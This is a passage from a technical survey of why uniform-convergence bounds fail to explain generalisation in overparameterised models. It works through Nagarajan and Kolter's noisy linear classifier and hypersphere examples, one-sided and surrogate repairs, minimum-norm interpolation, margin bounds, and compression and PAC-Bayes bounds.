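Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an optimiser may reach only a small part of the class, so the capacity that matters may be smaller than that of the whole class. Linear models offered an encouraging precedent. If SGD starts at zero, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If it then fits the data exactly, it must have found the solution with the smallest norm, even though nothing in the training objective favours a small norm.

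*Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes how researchers therefore looked for norms that SGD keeps small in deep networks, to use in bounds instead of the number of weights. However, Zhang and colleagues had found early evidence that a smaller norm need not mean lower test error. When they fitted a linear kernel model to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

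Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how the published bounds behave as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training data correctly with a margin of at least 10, meaning that the score of the right class beat every other score by 10. The bounds they evaluated have roughly the form

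(product of spectral norms) × (distance from initialisation) / (margin × √n),

where the spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and the distance is how far training has moved the weights.

These bounds increase with n because the numerator grows faster than the √n in the denominator. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n.

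| Network and training | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | n^(−0.43) | at least n^0.68 |
| Depth 5, width 1,024, 32 examples per step | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.07) |

At the rates in the first row, ten times as much data divides the test error by about 2.7 but multiplies the bounds by about 4.8. Unlike these bounds, the older ones based on the number of weights shrink with more data, as 1/√n. The bounds grew even faster in both narrower and wider networks, as n^0.94 at width 128 and n^0.79 at width 2,000. With the larger batches in the second row, the bounds do fall, but with an exponent about half that of the error.

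Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to improve the bounds. They replaced the lowest margins with the median margin, which ignores the half of the training data with smaller margins, but the bounds still grew as n^0.48. They also trained with squared loss, which doesn't push the weights towards infinity as the usual cross-entropy loss does, but the distance still grew at least as fast as n^0.3.

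Nagarajan and Kolter also considered measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights, which works for generalised linear models. But when they trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, the distance between the trained networks grew with n much as their distance from the initial weights did. It grew even when the two runs used the same data in a different order. A ball containing both networks must therefore be large, wherever its centre is. All the networks on the straight line between two such results had the same test error, so SGD seems to explore one wide region of good networks, and the width of this region inflates the bounds.

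These measurements only concern particular bounds, and a property other than these norms might still describe the outputs of SGD better. To rule this out, at least in some examples, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the best bound that a restriction to any such property could give.

### The tightest possible restriction

Fix the algorithm, the distribution, the number of examples n and the failure probability δ. Their definition then has three steps:

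1. Choose a collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. The bound has to hold on these samples.
2. Keep only the candidates that the algorithm outputs on samples in the collection.
3. Find the largest difference |F(h) − F_S(h)| over every remaining candidate h and every sample S in the collection.

The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value that any choice in step 1 can achieve. No other bound of this kind can be smaller, because if any more candidates were dropped, the bound would no longer cover the algorithm's output on some sample in the collection. Computing the tightest bound would require knowing the distribution, so nobody could do it in practice.

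Step 3 compares each candidate with every sample in the collection, including those the algorithm didn't use to produce it. If we compared each candidate only with its own training sample, we would be measuring the generalisation gap instead of testing uniform convergence.

An artificial learner shows how this comparison can go wrong. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero and some true rule determines their labels. The learner returns the true rule, except that it gives the wrong answer at −v for each training input v. Its test error is zero, because a fresh input almost surely misses these n points. Negating all the training inputs and labelling them correctly gives a second sample that was as likely to occur as the first, but the learned classifier gets every example in it wrong. The generalisation gap is zero, yet the tightest uniform convergence bound is 1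 for every δ below 1/2.

This learner must be given the true rule in advance, so it is weak evidence about real training. The linear example produces the same effect with plain gradient steps.

### A linear classifier with a million noise coordinates

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input in two parts. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it points in opposite directions for positive and negative examples. The noise part z is independent of the label. Its d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/d, so its squared length is close to 32.

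The classifier has weights a for the signal part and b for the noise part. Its score is the inner product of the weights with the input, and it predicts the sign of the score. All weights start at zero. The algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y times the score, which adds y times the input to the weights. After n examples,

a = 2n·u and b = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_n·z_n.

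The margin of an example is y times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The signal weights add ⟨2n·u, 2u⟩ = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to every margin. What the noise weights add depends on whether b contains the example's own noise. With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, there are three cases to compare:

- On a training example, b contains the term y_i·z_i, which adds ‖z_i‖², or about 32. The other 999 terms are nearly perpendicular to z_i and together add a random number with standard deviation 1. The margin is about 36.
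- On a new example, no term of b matches the noise. The margin is 4 plus a random number with standard deviation 1, so it is negative with probability about 0.00004.
- On a training example with its noise part negated, the matching term subtracts 32 instead of adding it. The margin is about −28.

So the classifier fits its training data and gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong. But it misclassifies all 1,000 examples in S′, the sample formed by negating the noise in every training example while keeping the signals and labels unchanged.

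### Why no excluded set of samples rescues the bound

The sample S′, formed by negating the noise in every example of S, is as likely as S. This is because a Gaussian vector centred at zero has the same density at z and −z, and the noise is independent of the rest of the example.

If δ = 0.05, the collection in step 1 may omit samples with a total probability of up to 5%, and their partners also have a total probability of at most 5%. So with probability at least 90%, a sample S and its partner S′ both belong to the collection. For almost every such S, the classifier h trained on S has F(h) of about 0.00004 and F_{S′}(h) = 1. The tightest bound is therefore at least 0.9999, although the true generalisation gap is about 0.00004.

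For a single classifier, we could exclude its bad sample, which has negligible probability. But each sample is the bad one for the classifier trained on its partner, so excluding all the bad samples would exclude every sample. The argument fails only if the collection omits one sample from every pair, which amounts to half of all samples.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove the general result for δ up to 1/4. If d is at least of order n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε), the generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, while the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε. (With the constants in their proof, n = 1,000 would call for more than ten million noise coordinates. The direct calculation above shows that one million is enough.)

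We can also negate the noise in only some of the examples. Each choice gives another equally likely sample, and the classifier trained on it is wrong on the original examples whose noise we negated and right on the others. Since we can negate any subset, the algorithm's typical outputs can produce almost every pattern of right and wrong answers on the original 1,000 examples. In this problem, then, the class can still fit random labels after we restrict it to the classifiers that training finds, even though the restriction was meant to prevent that.

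A standard norm-based bound gives a similar result. The weights have total length 6√n, or about 190, and the inputs have length about 5.7. With a margin of 36, the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers is 2·190·5.7/(36·√1,000), or about 1.9. More examples would not reduce it, because the length of the weights grows with √n. Centring the ball at the signal weights, where gradient steps on the population would have ended, lowers the bound only to about 1.8.

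Some published bounds vary with the classifier, for instance by growing with the norm of its weights. For most samples S, these must also be nearly 1, because the bound on the classifier trained on S still has to hold when the sample is S′.

Setting the noise weights b to zero, however, leaves a classifier that uses only the few signal coordinates, so it has a good uniform convergence bound as well as a low test error. But this bound applies to a different classifier, and the theorem implies that no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks are similar, with a simple overall decision boundary and many tiny fluctuations that depend on the training sample. They suggest that bounds for compressed or randomly perturbed networks may succeed because such changes suppress the fluctuations.

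### Two hyperspheres

The data in the linear example has coordinates that are pure noise, and these far outnumber the training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the usual way, on data with neither property.

Their inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions. One class is distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on n training examples, with n ranging from 4,096 to 65,536, using SGD with 64 examples per step and the same stopping rule as before. The test error fell at about n^(−0.5).

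To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight in or out to the other sphere and flipped its label. Because both classes are uniform on their spheres, the new sample has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new sample, even with more than 60,000 points, although it had not been trained to do so.

Plots of the decision boundary show why the network misclassifies the bad sample. Around a typical new point, the boundary runs between the two spheres, as it should. Near a training point, it bulges outwards or inwards, so the nearest point on the other sphere is on the wrong side. These bulges cover so little of the two spheres that a fresh example rarely lands in one. The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case, except that the misclassification of the bad sample was measured rather than proved.

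The effect depends on the size of the network and the radius of the outer sphere. If the network is too small for the number of examples, it misclassifies only part of the altered sample. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the altered sample perfectly, so the lower bound no longer followed. Nagarajan and Kolter offer what they call a very informal argument that small bulges still make bounds loose at radius 2. Real bounds use little knowledge of the distribution, so they would also have to hold for two spheres close enough together to fall inside the bulges. This claim is weaker than the one they prove for the linear classifier.

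Nagarajan and Kolter do prove that uniform convergence fails for one type of network, with infinite width, exponential activations and trainable weights only in the last layer. The data again have a signal part and a noise part, but the number of noise coordinates only has to grow like ln n. The network is mathematically still a linear model on a fixed set of features, so the proof does little to explain how ordinary networks learn their features.

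### How this differs from Feldman's result

Feldman proved his lower bound for the whole ball, which left open the possibility of a better bound that covers only the outputs of a sensible algorithm, and his problem does have one. If an algorithm always returns the origin, as SGD does when started there, step 2 of the definition leaves the origin as the only candidate. Its population and empirical risks are equal on every sample, so the bound is zero.

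| | Convex problem of 2016 | Linear classifier of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the bound covers | The whole unit ball | Only the algorithm's outputs on typical samples |
| Distribution | The worst case for the given dimension | One fixed distribution for each n |
| Misleading case | A candidate with an empirical risk far below its population risk | A classifier with an empirical risk far above its population risk, on a sample other than its own |
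| Quality of learning | Some ERM has an excess risk of 1/4 | The algorithm makes almost no errors |
| Effect of restricting to a good algorithm | The failure disappears | The failure remains |

The 2019 result is therefore a stronger criticism of the proof method, and it involves no learner that generalises badly. It also differs from benign underfitting, where SGD's output has a large generalisation gap. In the 2019 result the gap is tiny, but the uniform convergence bound is still vacuous.

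Nagarajan and Kolter's result doesn't contradict the theorem that a class of binary classifiers is learnable exactly when it has uniform convergence. Learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas they consider one algorithm on one distribution. An algorithm can do well on that distribution even if the class of its outputs isn't learnable in general.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, add that the number of examples matters. With enough data, the finite-class formula guarantees a small gap for any network with 32-bit weights. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, it takes about 110 billion examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. ImageNet has only 1.28 million images, so the formula doesn't help explain ResNet-50's success on it.

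The linear example also depends on the number of examples, n, because u has length 1/√n, so the signal is weaker when n is larger. If we keep the distribution for n = 1,000 but train on 10,000 examples, the signal weights add 40 to every margin. This outweighs the 32 that the negated noise subtracts, and the classifier gets more than 99% of the negated sample right. So for any one such distribution, negating the noise breaks the bound only over a limited range of sample sizes, much as Feldman's bad minimiser disappears once n is well above d/6.

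### Stability as an alternative, and the limits of the result

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as a more promising tool, and it handles their linear example if we average over typical samples. Replacing one training example lowers the margin on the removed example from about 36 to about 4, which almost always leaves the prediction correct, so the expected generalisation gap is tiny. But this is close to calculating the test error directly, since it measures how the classifier does on an example it hasn't seen.

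Chatterjee and Zielinski develop this idea for deep networks. They argue that gradient descent is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, because no single example has much influence on the result. With random labels, the gradients have little in common, and the network has to fit the examples more or less one by one. In the linear example, the signal parts of the 1,000 steps all point the same way, so their sum is 1,000 times as long as a single signal part. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, so their sum is only about 32 times as long as a single noise part.

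Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result covers only training without explicit regularisation, so uniform convergence might still explain generalisation in networks trained with, for example, weight decay. They regard the unregularised case as the real puzzle, since networks generalise well there too.

The more serious limit is that their bound is two-sided, so it requires the empirical risk to be neither much lower nor much higher than the population risk. A learner only needs protection against an empirical risk that is much too low, which makes a bad classifier look good. In the linear example only the opposite error occurs, when a good classifier looks terrible on the negated sample. Every classifier in the restricted class has a population risk of about 0.00004, so a one-sided bound on F(h) − F_S(h) over this class would be just as small. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques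 all control both directions, that making them one-sided is not easy, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network, which look one-sided, have a version of the same problem. A one-sided bound over this class would also be close to circular, because showing that it is small requires already knowing that everything the algorithm outputs has a low population risk.

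## Repaired forms of uniform convergence and their limits, 2020 to 2026

### Bounding the risk from one side

The simplest repair is to drop the half of uniform convergence that fails in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. One-sided uniform convergence requires F(h) − F_S(h) ≤ ε for every h in the class, but lets the empirical risk exceed the true risk by any amount. This is enough for learning, because the proof for ERMs needs the other half only at the best hypothesis in the class, which does not depend on the sample. Ebtekar and colleagues note that requiring the other half for every h increases Rademacher bounds by only a small constant factor, but could loosen bounds from other methods far more.

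In the 2019 example, a one-sided bound over the algorithm's typical outputs would be tiny. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out that the same is true of any algorithm that usually predicts well, because losses are never negative and so F(h) − F_S(h) is at most F(h). In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) add that the example would matter to someone trying to prove that an algorithm predicts badly.

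This guarantee is too easy to obtain, because the class may depend on the distribution, which the designer of a bound doesn't know. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a single class to serve a whole family of distributions. For each distribution in the family, the class must contain the algorithm's output and the bound must hold, each with probability at least 3/4. The paper proves that, under this requirement, one-sided bounds can fail too.

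In the linear example, with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, suppose the family contains the original distribution and its mirror image, in which every signal points the other way. If we draw a sample S from the original distribution, reverse its signals and train on the result, the new classifier's signal weights subtract 4 from every margin on the original distribution instead of adding 4. On S, each example's own noise still adds 32, so the margins are about 28 and the classifier makes no errors. On new examples from the original distribution, the margins are about −4 and the classifier is wrong 99.996% of the time. The class must include such classifiers because the algorithm returns them under the mirrored distribution, so the one-sided gap is almost 1.

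One-sided bounds don't rescue Feldman's ball either, since his missing directions have an empirical risk that is too low.

### Bounding a simpler predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided requirement but apply it to a different predictor. They compare the learned predictor h with a surrogate Q, which resembles h but depends less on the details of the sample:

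F(h) − F_S(h) = (F(h) − F(Q)) + (F(Q) − F_S(Q)) + (F_S(Q) − F_S(h)).

Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates bounds the middle bracket, and the other two need separate arguments. The surrogate appears only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it.

In the linear example, the obvious surrogate is the classifier without its noise weights. Its margin is 4 on every example, so F(Q) and F_S(Q) are both zero. The learned classifier makes no training errors, so the last bracket is also zero. The whole gap of 0.00004 therefore comes from the first bracket, which measures how often the noise weights overturn a correct prediction.

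Uniform convergence contributes nothing to the argument here, because the signal weights are the same for every sample and so the class of surrogates has only one member. The argument depends on calculating how rarely the noise weights outweigh the signal, which is the same calculation that gave the test error earlier.

Negrea and colleagues are aware of this danger. Their general recipe for a surrogate is to redraw part of the sample at random and retrain. The resulting random predictor has the same population risk as h on average, so the first bracket vanishes. If the whole sample is redrawn, Q no longer depends on the sample, and bounding its empirical risk amounts to bounding the risk of h directly, while Q is just h if none of it is redrawn. Both extremes restate the original problem, so the method is useful only between them.

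Negrea and colleagues' test case resembles the artificial learner that is wrong only at the negatives of its training inputs. Here the inputs are strings of random bits, and the learner is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training strings. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string, which cuts the error on the sample of opposite strings from 1 to about 2^(−k). For 1,000 strings of 100 bits, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.014 if the surrogate discards 20 bits per string, and vacuous if it discards 10. The example shows that the method can work, but not that it is needed there, because counting the strings on which the learner errs already shows that the true gap is at most 1,000/2^100.

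### Regression with many weak features

Zhou and colleagues study a regression problem in which fitting the noise does no harm. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which are independent standard Gaussians, and a huge number of weak "junk" coordinates with total variance λ. The label is a linear function of the signal coordinates, with weights w\*, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The loss is the squared error, so no predictor has a population risk below σ². The number of junk coordinates goes to infinity first, with the sample size n fixed, and then n grows with λ/n going to zero.

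The learner returns the interpolator (exact fit to the training data) with the smallest norm, as gradient descent from the origin does. To see why it predicts well, note that the junk parts of different examples are almost exactly perpendicular, and each has squared length λ. Weights along one example's junk part therefore change the prediction on that example and on no other. If the signal weights w_S leave an error r_i on example i, junk weights of squared length r_i²/λ remove it. So the learner minimises

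‖w_S‖² + (1/λ)·Σ_i r_i².

Multiplying by λ turns this into ridge regression on the signal coordinates with penalty λ. The junk part of a new example is almost perpendicular to those of all the training examples, so the junk weights hardly affect its prediction. The interpolator therefore has zero training error but predicts like the ridge solution, and its population risk approaches σ².

If σ² = 1, λ = 100 and n = 10,000, the junk weights have to fit about 10,000 units of squared noise. Each unit adds 1/100 to the interpolator's squared norm, which is therefore about 100, plus a small contribution from w\*.

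### A norm ball fails from both sides

The usual argument would cover every weight vector whose norm is at most the interpolator's. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest two-sided gap over this ball grows without limit, at least as fast as √(n/λ). They expected the one-sided gap to diverge too, but did not prove it. Ebtekar and colleagues proved this in 2026 for every problem of this kind with at least one signal coordinate.

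If we ignore the length of w\* and small sampling errors, their bad predictor in the numerical case differs from w\* in two ways. The weight on one signal coordinate changes by √50, or about 7.07, which raises the population risk from 1 to 51. The predictor also has added junk weights of the same length, in the direction that best cancels the resulting error on the training examples. They cancel about 10% of that error on the training examples and none of it on new examples, so the training error is 1 + 50·0.9² = 41.5. The total change has length 10, the same as the interpolator, and the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by 9.5.

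More data makes this worse. With a million examples and the same λ, there is 100 times as much noise to fit, so the squared norm rises to about 10,000. The junk weights can now cancel only 1% of the mistake, but the mistake can be much bigger, and the gap is about 100.

Restricting the class to the algorithm's typical outputs removes the divergence, but Zhou and colleagues show that a two-sided bound over any such class is still at least 3σ² in the limit. Their proof negates the junk coordinates. An interpolator trained on the negated sample has junk weights that double the noise on the original examples instead of removing it, so its error on those examples is 4σ², while its population risk is σ². The true generalisation gap is σ², so no bound of this type can be used to prove that the risk approaches σ². The result also covers many other interpolators, including the one with the smallest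 ℓ1 norm.

### Counting only interpolators

The predictors that break these bounds do not fit the training data, whereas the learner always does. Zhou and colleagues therefore bound

the largest F(w) over all w with F_S(w) = 0 and ‖w‖ ≤ B.

This notion is weaker than ordinary uniform convergence because the class now depends on the sample. But it is an established notion, and the theory of learning without noise has relied on it since Valiant's work in 1984. It also makes one-sided and two-sided bounds equivalent, because every member of the class has zero empirical risk.

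If B is α times the norm of the shortest interpolator, the worst risk in the class tends to exactly α²σ². The calculation has three parts:

1. Any other interpolator differs from the shortest one by a vector v that changes no training prediction. The two are perpendicular, so v can have squared length up to (α² − 1)·σ²n/λ.
2. To harm new predictions, v must change the signal weights. Its junk weights must then cancel the change on all n examples, which takes n/λ units of squared junk length for each unit of squared signal length. Only about λ/n of the squared length of v can therefore go into the signal.
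3. Multiplying these gives an added risk of at most (α² − 1)·σ², on top of the σ² that the shortest interpolator already has.

With n = 10,000 and λ = 100, an interpolator 10% longer than the shortest has 21 more units of squared length. Only about 1% of that excess can add to its risk, which is therefore at most about 1.21. This bound requires a predictor to be both short and an interpolator. The ball also contains short predictors that don't interpolate and have a gap of 9.5, and interpolators of unlimited length can have arbitrarily high risk.

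The 2026 proof does not rule out this repair, because the proof's bad predictor has a training error of 41.5 and is not in the class. Nor does it rule out one-sided bounds over the algorithm's typical outputs, though these remain close to circular. It does rule out the explanation that the learned weights predict well simply because they are short.

The surrogate approach also still works. For minimum-norm regression, Negrea and colleagues use as the surrogate the shortest interpolator of the same training inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, so the middle bracket goes to zero. The last bracket is the average squared noise in the sample, which tends to σ², and the first bracket, the harm from fitting that noise, goes to zero. Uniform convergence therefore accounts for learning the signal, while a separate calculation shows that fitting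 the noise is harmless. But the argument gives no prediction for interpolators slightly longer than the shortest, an objection that Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) raise in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*.

### From junk features to general Gaussian data

Bounds on interpolators must be unusually sharp. The result above suggests that every interpolator of norm at most B has a population risk of at most about B²·M/n, where M is the average squared length of an input. In the numerical case this is 100·100/10,000 = 1, which equals σ². With an extra factor of 2, the bound would no longer show that the risk approaches the noise level. A 2010 theorem by Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari gives a bound of this form, but with an extra factor of 200,000·log³(n). In a 2019 talk, Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds were tight enough to explain interpolation, and that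 there was "no reason they should exist".

Koehler and colleagues proved the rule for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Their theorem also replaces the ball with any compact set of weight vectors and measures the set's size by its Gaussian width. This width is the largest absolute inner product between a vector of independent standard Gaussians and any point of the set, averaged over draws of the Gaussian vector. If W is the width after rescaling the weight vectors so that the length of each equals the standard deviation of its predictions, then every interpolator in the set has a population risk of at most about W²/n.

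The proof uses a theorem about Gaussian processes to replace the random table of inputs with two random vectors. Roughly, a predictor with population risk F makes errors of typical size √F. To cancel all n of them on the sample, the inner product of its weights with a random vector must be at least √(nF). No member of the set has an inner product with that vector much larger than W, so F can't be much larger than W²/n.

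To apply this to the shortest interpolator, Koehler and colleagues also bound its norm. They split the directions of the input space into strong and weak ones. If T is the total variance in the weak directions, the risk is at most about

(σ + ‖w\*‖·√(T/n))².

This tends to σ² if the number of strong directions and the variance T are both small compared with n, and T is spread over far more than n weak directions. These conditions are slightly more general than those Peter Bartlett and colleagues had found by other methods.

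The bound is loose at moderate sample sizes. For σ = 1, ‖w\*‖ = 1, T = 100 and n = 10,000, it gives 1.21, while the true risk is very close to 1. With the proven value of its constant, the theorem applies at 95% confidence only for n above 13,000.

The theorem also gave the first proof that the test error of the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm can approach the noise level on Gaussian inputs with noisy labels. That result needs log d to grow faster than n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of examples. For 100 examples, e^n is already about 10^43.

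If every interpolator has high risk, no bound on interpolators can show that one has low risk. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with n examples and p Gaussian coordinates, even the best interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, has an average risk of σ²·(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). With twice as many coordinates as examples, this risk is about 2σ². Koehler and colleagues expect their results to extend beyond Gaussian data, but they leave that case and deep networks open.

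### How much the bounds lose

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, measured the loss in a model closer to a neural network. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the second layer. They derived exact formulas for three quantities in the limit of high dimension:

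- the largest one-sided gap over a norm ball
- the largest risk of any interpolator in that ball
- the actual risk of the shortest interpolator.

The ball's radius has to be slightly larger than the norm of the shortest interpolator, and in their plots the squared radius is 1.5 times the squared norm. The table shows how each quantity changes with m, the number of examples divided by the input dimension, when the network is very wide. For noisy labels, the entries give the amount above the noise level.

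| Quantity | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided gap over the ball | m^(−1/2) | m^(1/2) |
| Worst interpolator in the ball | m^(−1) | constant |
| Shortest interpolator | m^(−2) | m^(−1) |

Without noise, ten times as much data divides the true risk by 100, the bound for interpolators by 10 and the bound for the ball by about 3. Both bounds show that the risk goes to zero, but understate how fast. With noise, the squared norm of the shortest interpolator grows in proportion to m, and the bound for the ball grows with it. The bound for interpolators doesn't keep growing, but it settles at a constant while the true excess risk keeps falling.

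The size of the ball may account for that constant. In the junk-feature problem, a ball whose squared radius is 1.5 times the minimum contains interpolators with a risk of 1.5σ², regardless of the amount of data. Koehler and colleagues point out that the gap might disappear here too if the radius approached the minimum.

As the width N (the number of features) grows, both bounds approach their limits at the same rate as the true risk, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/N. Yang and colleagues obtained all these rates by fitting slopes to their exact formulas, which rest on some unproved technical assumptions about random matrices.

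### Bounds that use only the learned model

Many published bounds combine a property of the learned model, such as its norm, with the number of examples n and the confidence level. Bartlett and Long prove that for the interpolator with the smallest norm, every valid excess-risk bound of this kind must sometimes be very loose, whether or not its proof uses uniform convergence. They assume that the bound is valid for a broad set of distributions with light tails, and that it never gets worse by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size. Under these assumptions, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which, for most sample sizes, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n while the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

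The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned model. In the first, the inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat. In the second, a list of n inputs is drawn from that distribution in advance, and each example consists of an input chosen at random from the list and a fresh noisy label.

A sample of n examples from the list contains about 37% of the inputs exactly once. For each of these inputs, the interpolator reproduces one noisy label, and the next label for the same input will have different noise. Its expected squared error on these inputs is therefore 2σ², while the lowest achievable is σ². Since these inputs make up about 37% of the distribution, the excess risk is at least about 0.37σ².

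Merging the repeated inputs in the sample and averaging their labels leaves the shortest interpolator unchanged. The merged sample has about 0.63n examples and looks just like one from a continuous distribution with slightly different label noise. A bound that depends only on the model and the sample size therefore cannot differ much between the two cases. It has to be large when inputs repeat, so it is also large in the continuous case, even though the interpolator predicts well there.

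Koehler and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the positive results on interpolators, because those results use the training error. When inputs come from the list, repeated inputs carry conflicting labels that no predictor can fit, so the training error is about 0.37σ², whereas with continuous inputs it is zero. The training error therefore distinguishes the two cases, but many model-based bounds for interpolators leave it out.

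### Margins close to the maximum

For linear classifiers, the counterpart of a short interpolator is a classifier with a large margin relative to the length of its weights. Gradient descent on the logistic loss pushes this ratio towards its maximum. In the linear example, the original classifier has margins of about 36 and weights of length 190, which gives very nearly the maximum ratio. The classifier with reversed signal weights has the same length and margins of about 28, or 78% of the maximum, yet it misclassifies 99.996% of new examples.

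Classical margin bounds cannot separate the original classifier from the reversed one. A bound proportional to 1/margin must be at least 0.9999 for the reversed classifier, so it is at least 0.78 for the original, whose true error is 0.00004. Dropping the signal weights gives a classifier that guesses at random but still reaches about 94% of the maximum margin. So in this example, a margin-based guarantee can apply only to classifiers with margins above that level.

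Glasgow and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for two problems. One is a version of the linear example. In the other, the signal points along one of two perpendicular lines, in either direction, and the label depends on which line. No linear classifier can solve this, so they study a two-layer network with a trained first layer. In both problems, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum makes almost no errors on new data. If the signal is weaker, even the classifier with the largest margin may fail. Over a range of signal strengths, the guarantee holds even though one-sided uniform convergence fails.

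Their proof does not use uniform convergence. It shows that a classifier this close to the maximum margin must contain both a signal part and a part that memorises the noise, because leaving out either would reduce the margin too much. The memorising part makes uniform convergence fail but has little influence on new examples. The results require the dimension to be at least a constant multiple of the number of examples. When there are far more examples than dimensions, uniform convergence should work for both problems.

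Closeness to the best solution matters much more in the linear classification example than in regression. A classifier with 78% of the maximum margin needs weights 1.29 times as long as the shortest possible to give every training example a margin of at least 1. At the same ratio, an interpolator in the junk-feature regression problem has a risk of at most about 1.65σ², but a classifier in the linear classification example can be almost always wrong.

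## Bounds that give informative numbers for large networks, 2017 to 2026

Uniform convergence sets one error margin for a whole class of models, so a rich class gets a wide margin even for its simplest member. Complexity is more likely to explain generalisation if each model gets its own margin, based on the number of bits needed to describe it. Since 2017, researchers have used this idea to prove error bounds that are better than random guessing for networks with far more weights than training examples.

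### Charging each model for its own description

The proof is the union bound with unequal shares. Before seeing any data, give each candidate h a weight P(h), so that the weights sum to at most 1. This weighting is called the prior. The finite-class argument divides the failure probability δ equally among the candidates, whereas here h gets the share P(h)·δ. If the losses lie in an interval of length Δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²) that F(h) exceeds F_S(h) by t or more. Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives the margin for h. The shares sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

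F(h) ≤ F_S(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Wilson (2025) calls this the countable hypothesis bound in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the sample, but a badly chosen prior makes it loose.

File size supplies a prior. Fix a file format in advance and halve the weight of a model for every extra bit in its file. After a small correction for recording the file's length, a model with a file of C bits has

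ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

One can train a network in any way, compress it, and calculate the bound from the compressed file's size and the training error. Anything fixed beforehand, such as the architecture and the decompression program, does not count towards the file size.

With δ = 0.05, a classifier with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images has a vacuous penalty of about 15. If the network compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the description contributes 8,000·ln 2, or about 5,545, the length correction adds 18 and the confidence term adds 3. Dividing the total by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 0.236. If the compressed network mislabels 5% of the training images, its error on new images is therefore at most 28.6%, with 95% confidence.

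For an error rate, the penalty stays below 1 only if the file has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. This is why the bound can be informative for real labels but not for the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. Recording a random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits 50,000 such labels can reconstruct all the labels, so for almost every random labelling the file needs about 166,000 bits, which makes the penalty 1.07. With real labels, the same architecture may produce a much shorter file.

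Unequal margins also help in Feldman's problem with 600 dimensions and 100 examples. Give half the prior weight to the origin and spread the rest evenly over the 2^100 points w̄. At δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.07 for the origin and 0.30 for a missing direction, whose true gap is 0.25. (It helps that the origin is a good solution here. Whether some prior works for every convex problem is a harder question.)

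### The first informative bounds, on handwritten digits

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that outputs a distribution Q over models and draws a fresh model from Q for every prediction. The charge becomes KL(Q‖P), the relative entropy, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one model, this is ln(1/P(h)) again. Write F(Q) and F_S(Q) for the average error rates of the models drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

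kl(F_S(Q)‖F(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) compares two coins with those probabilities of heads.

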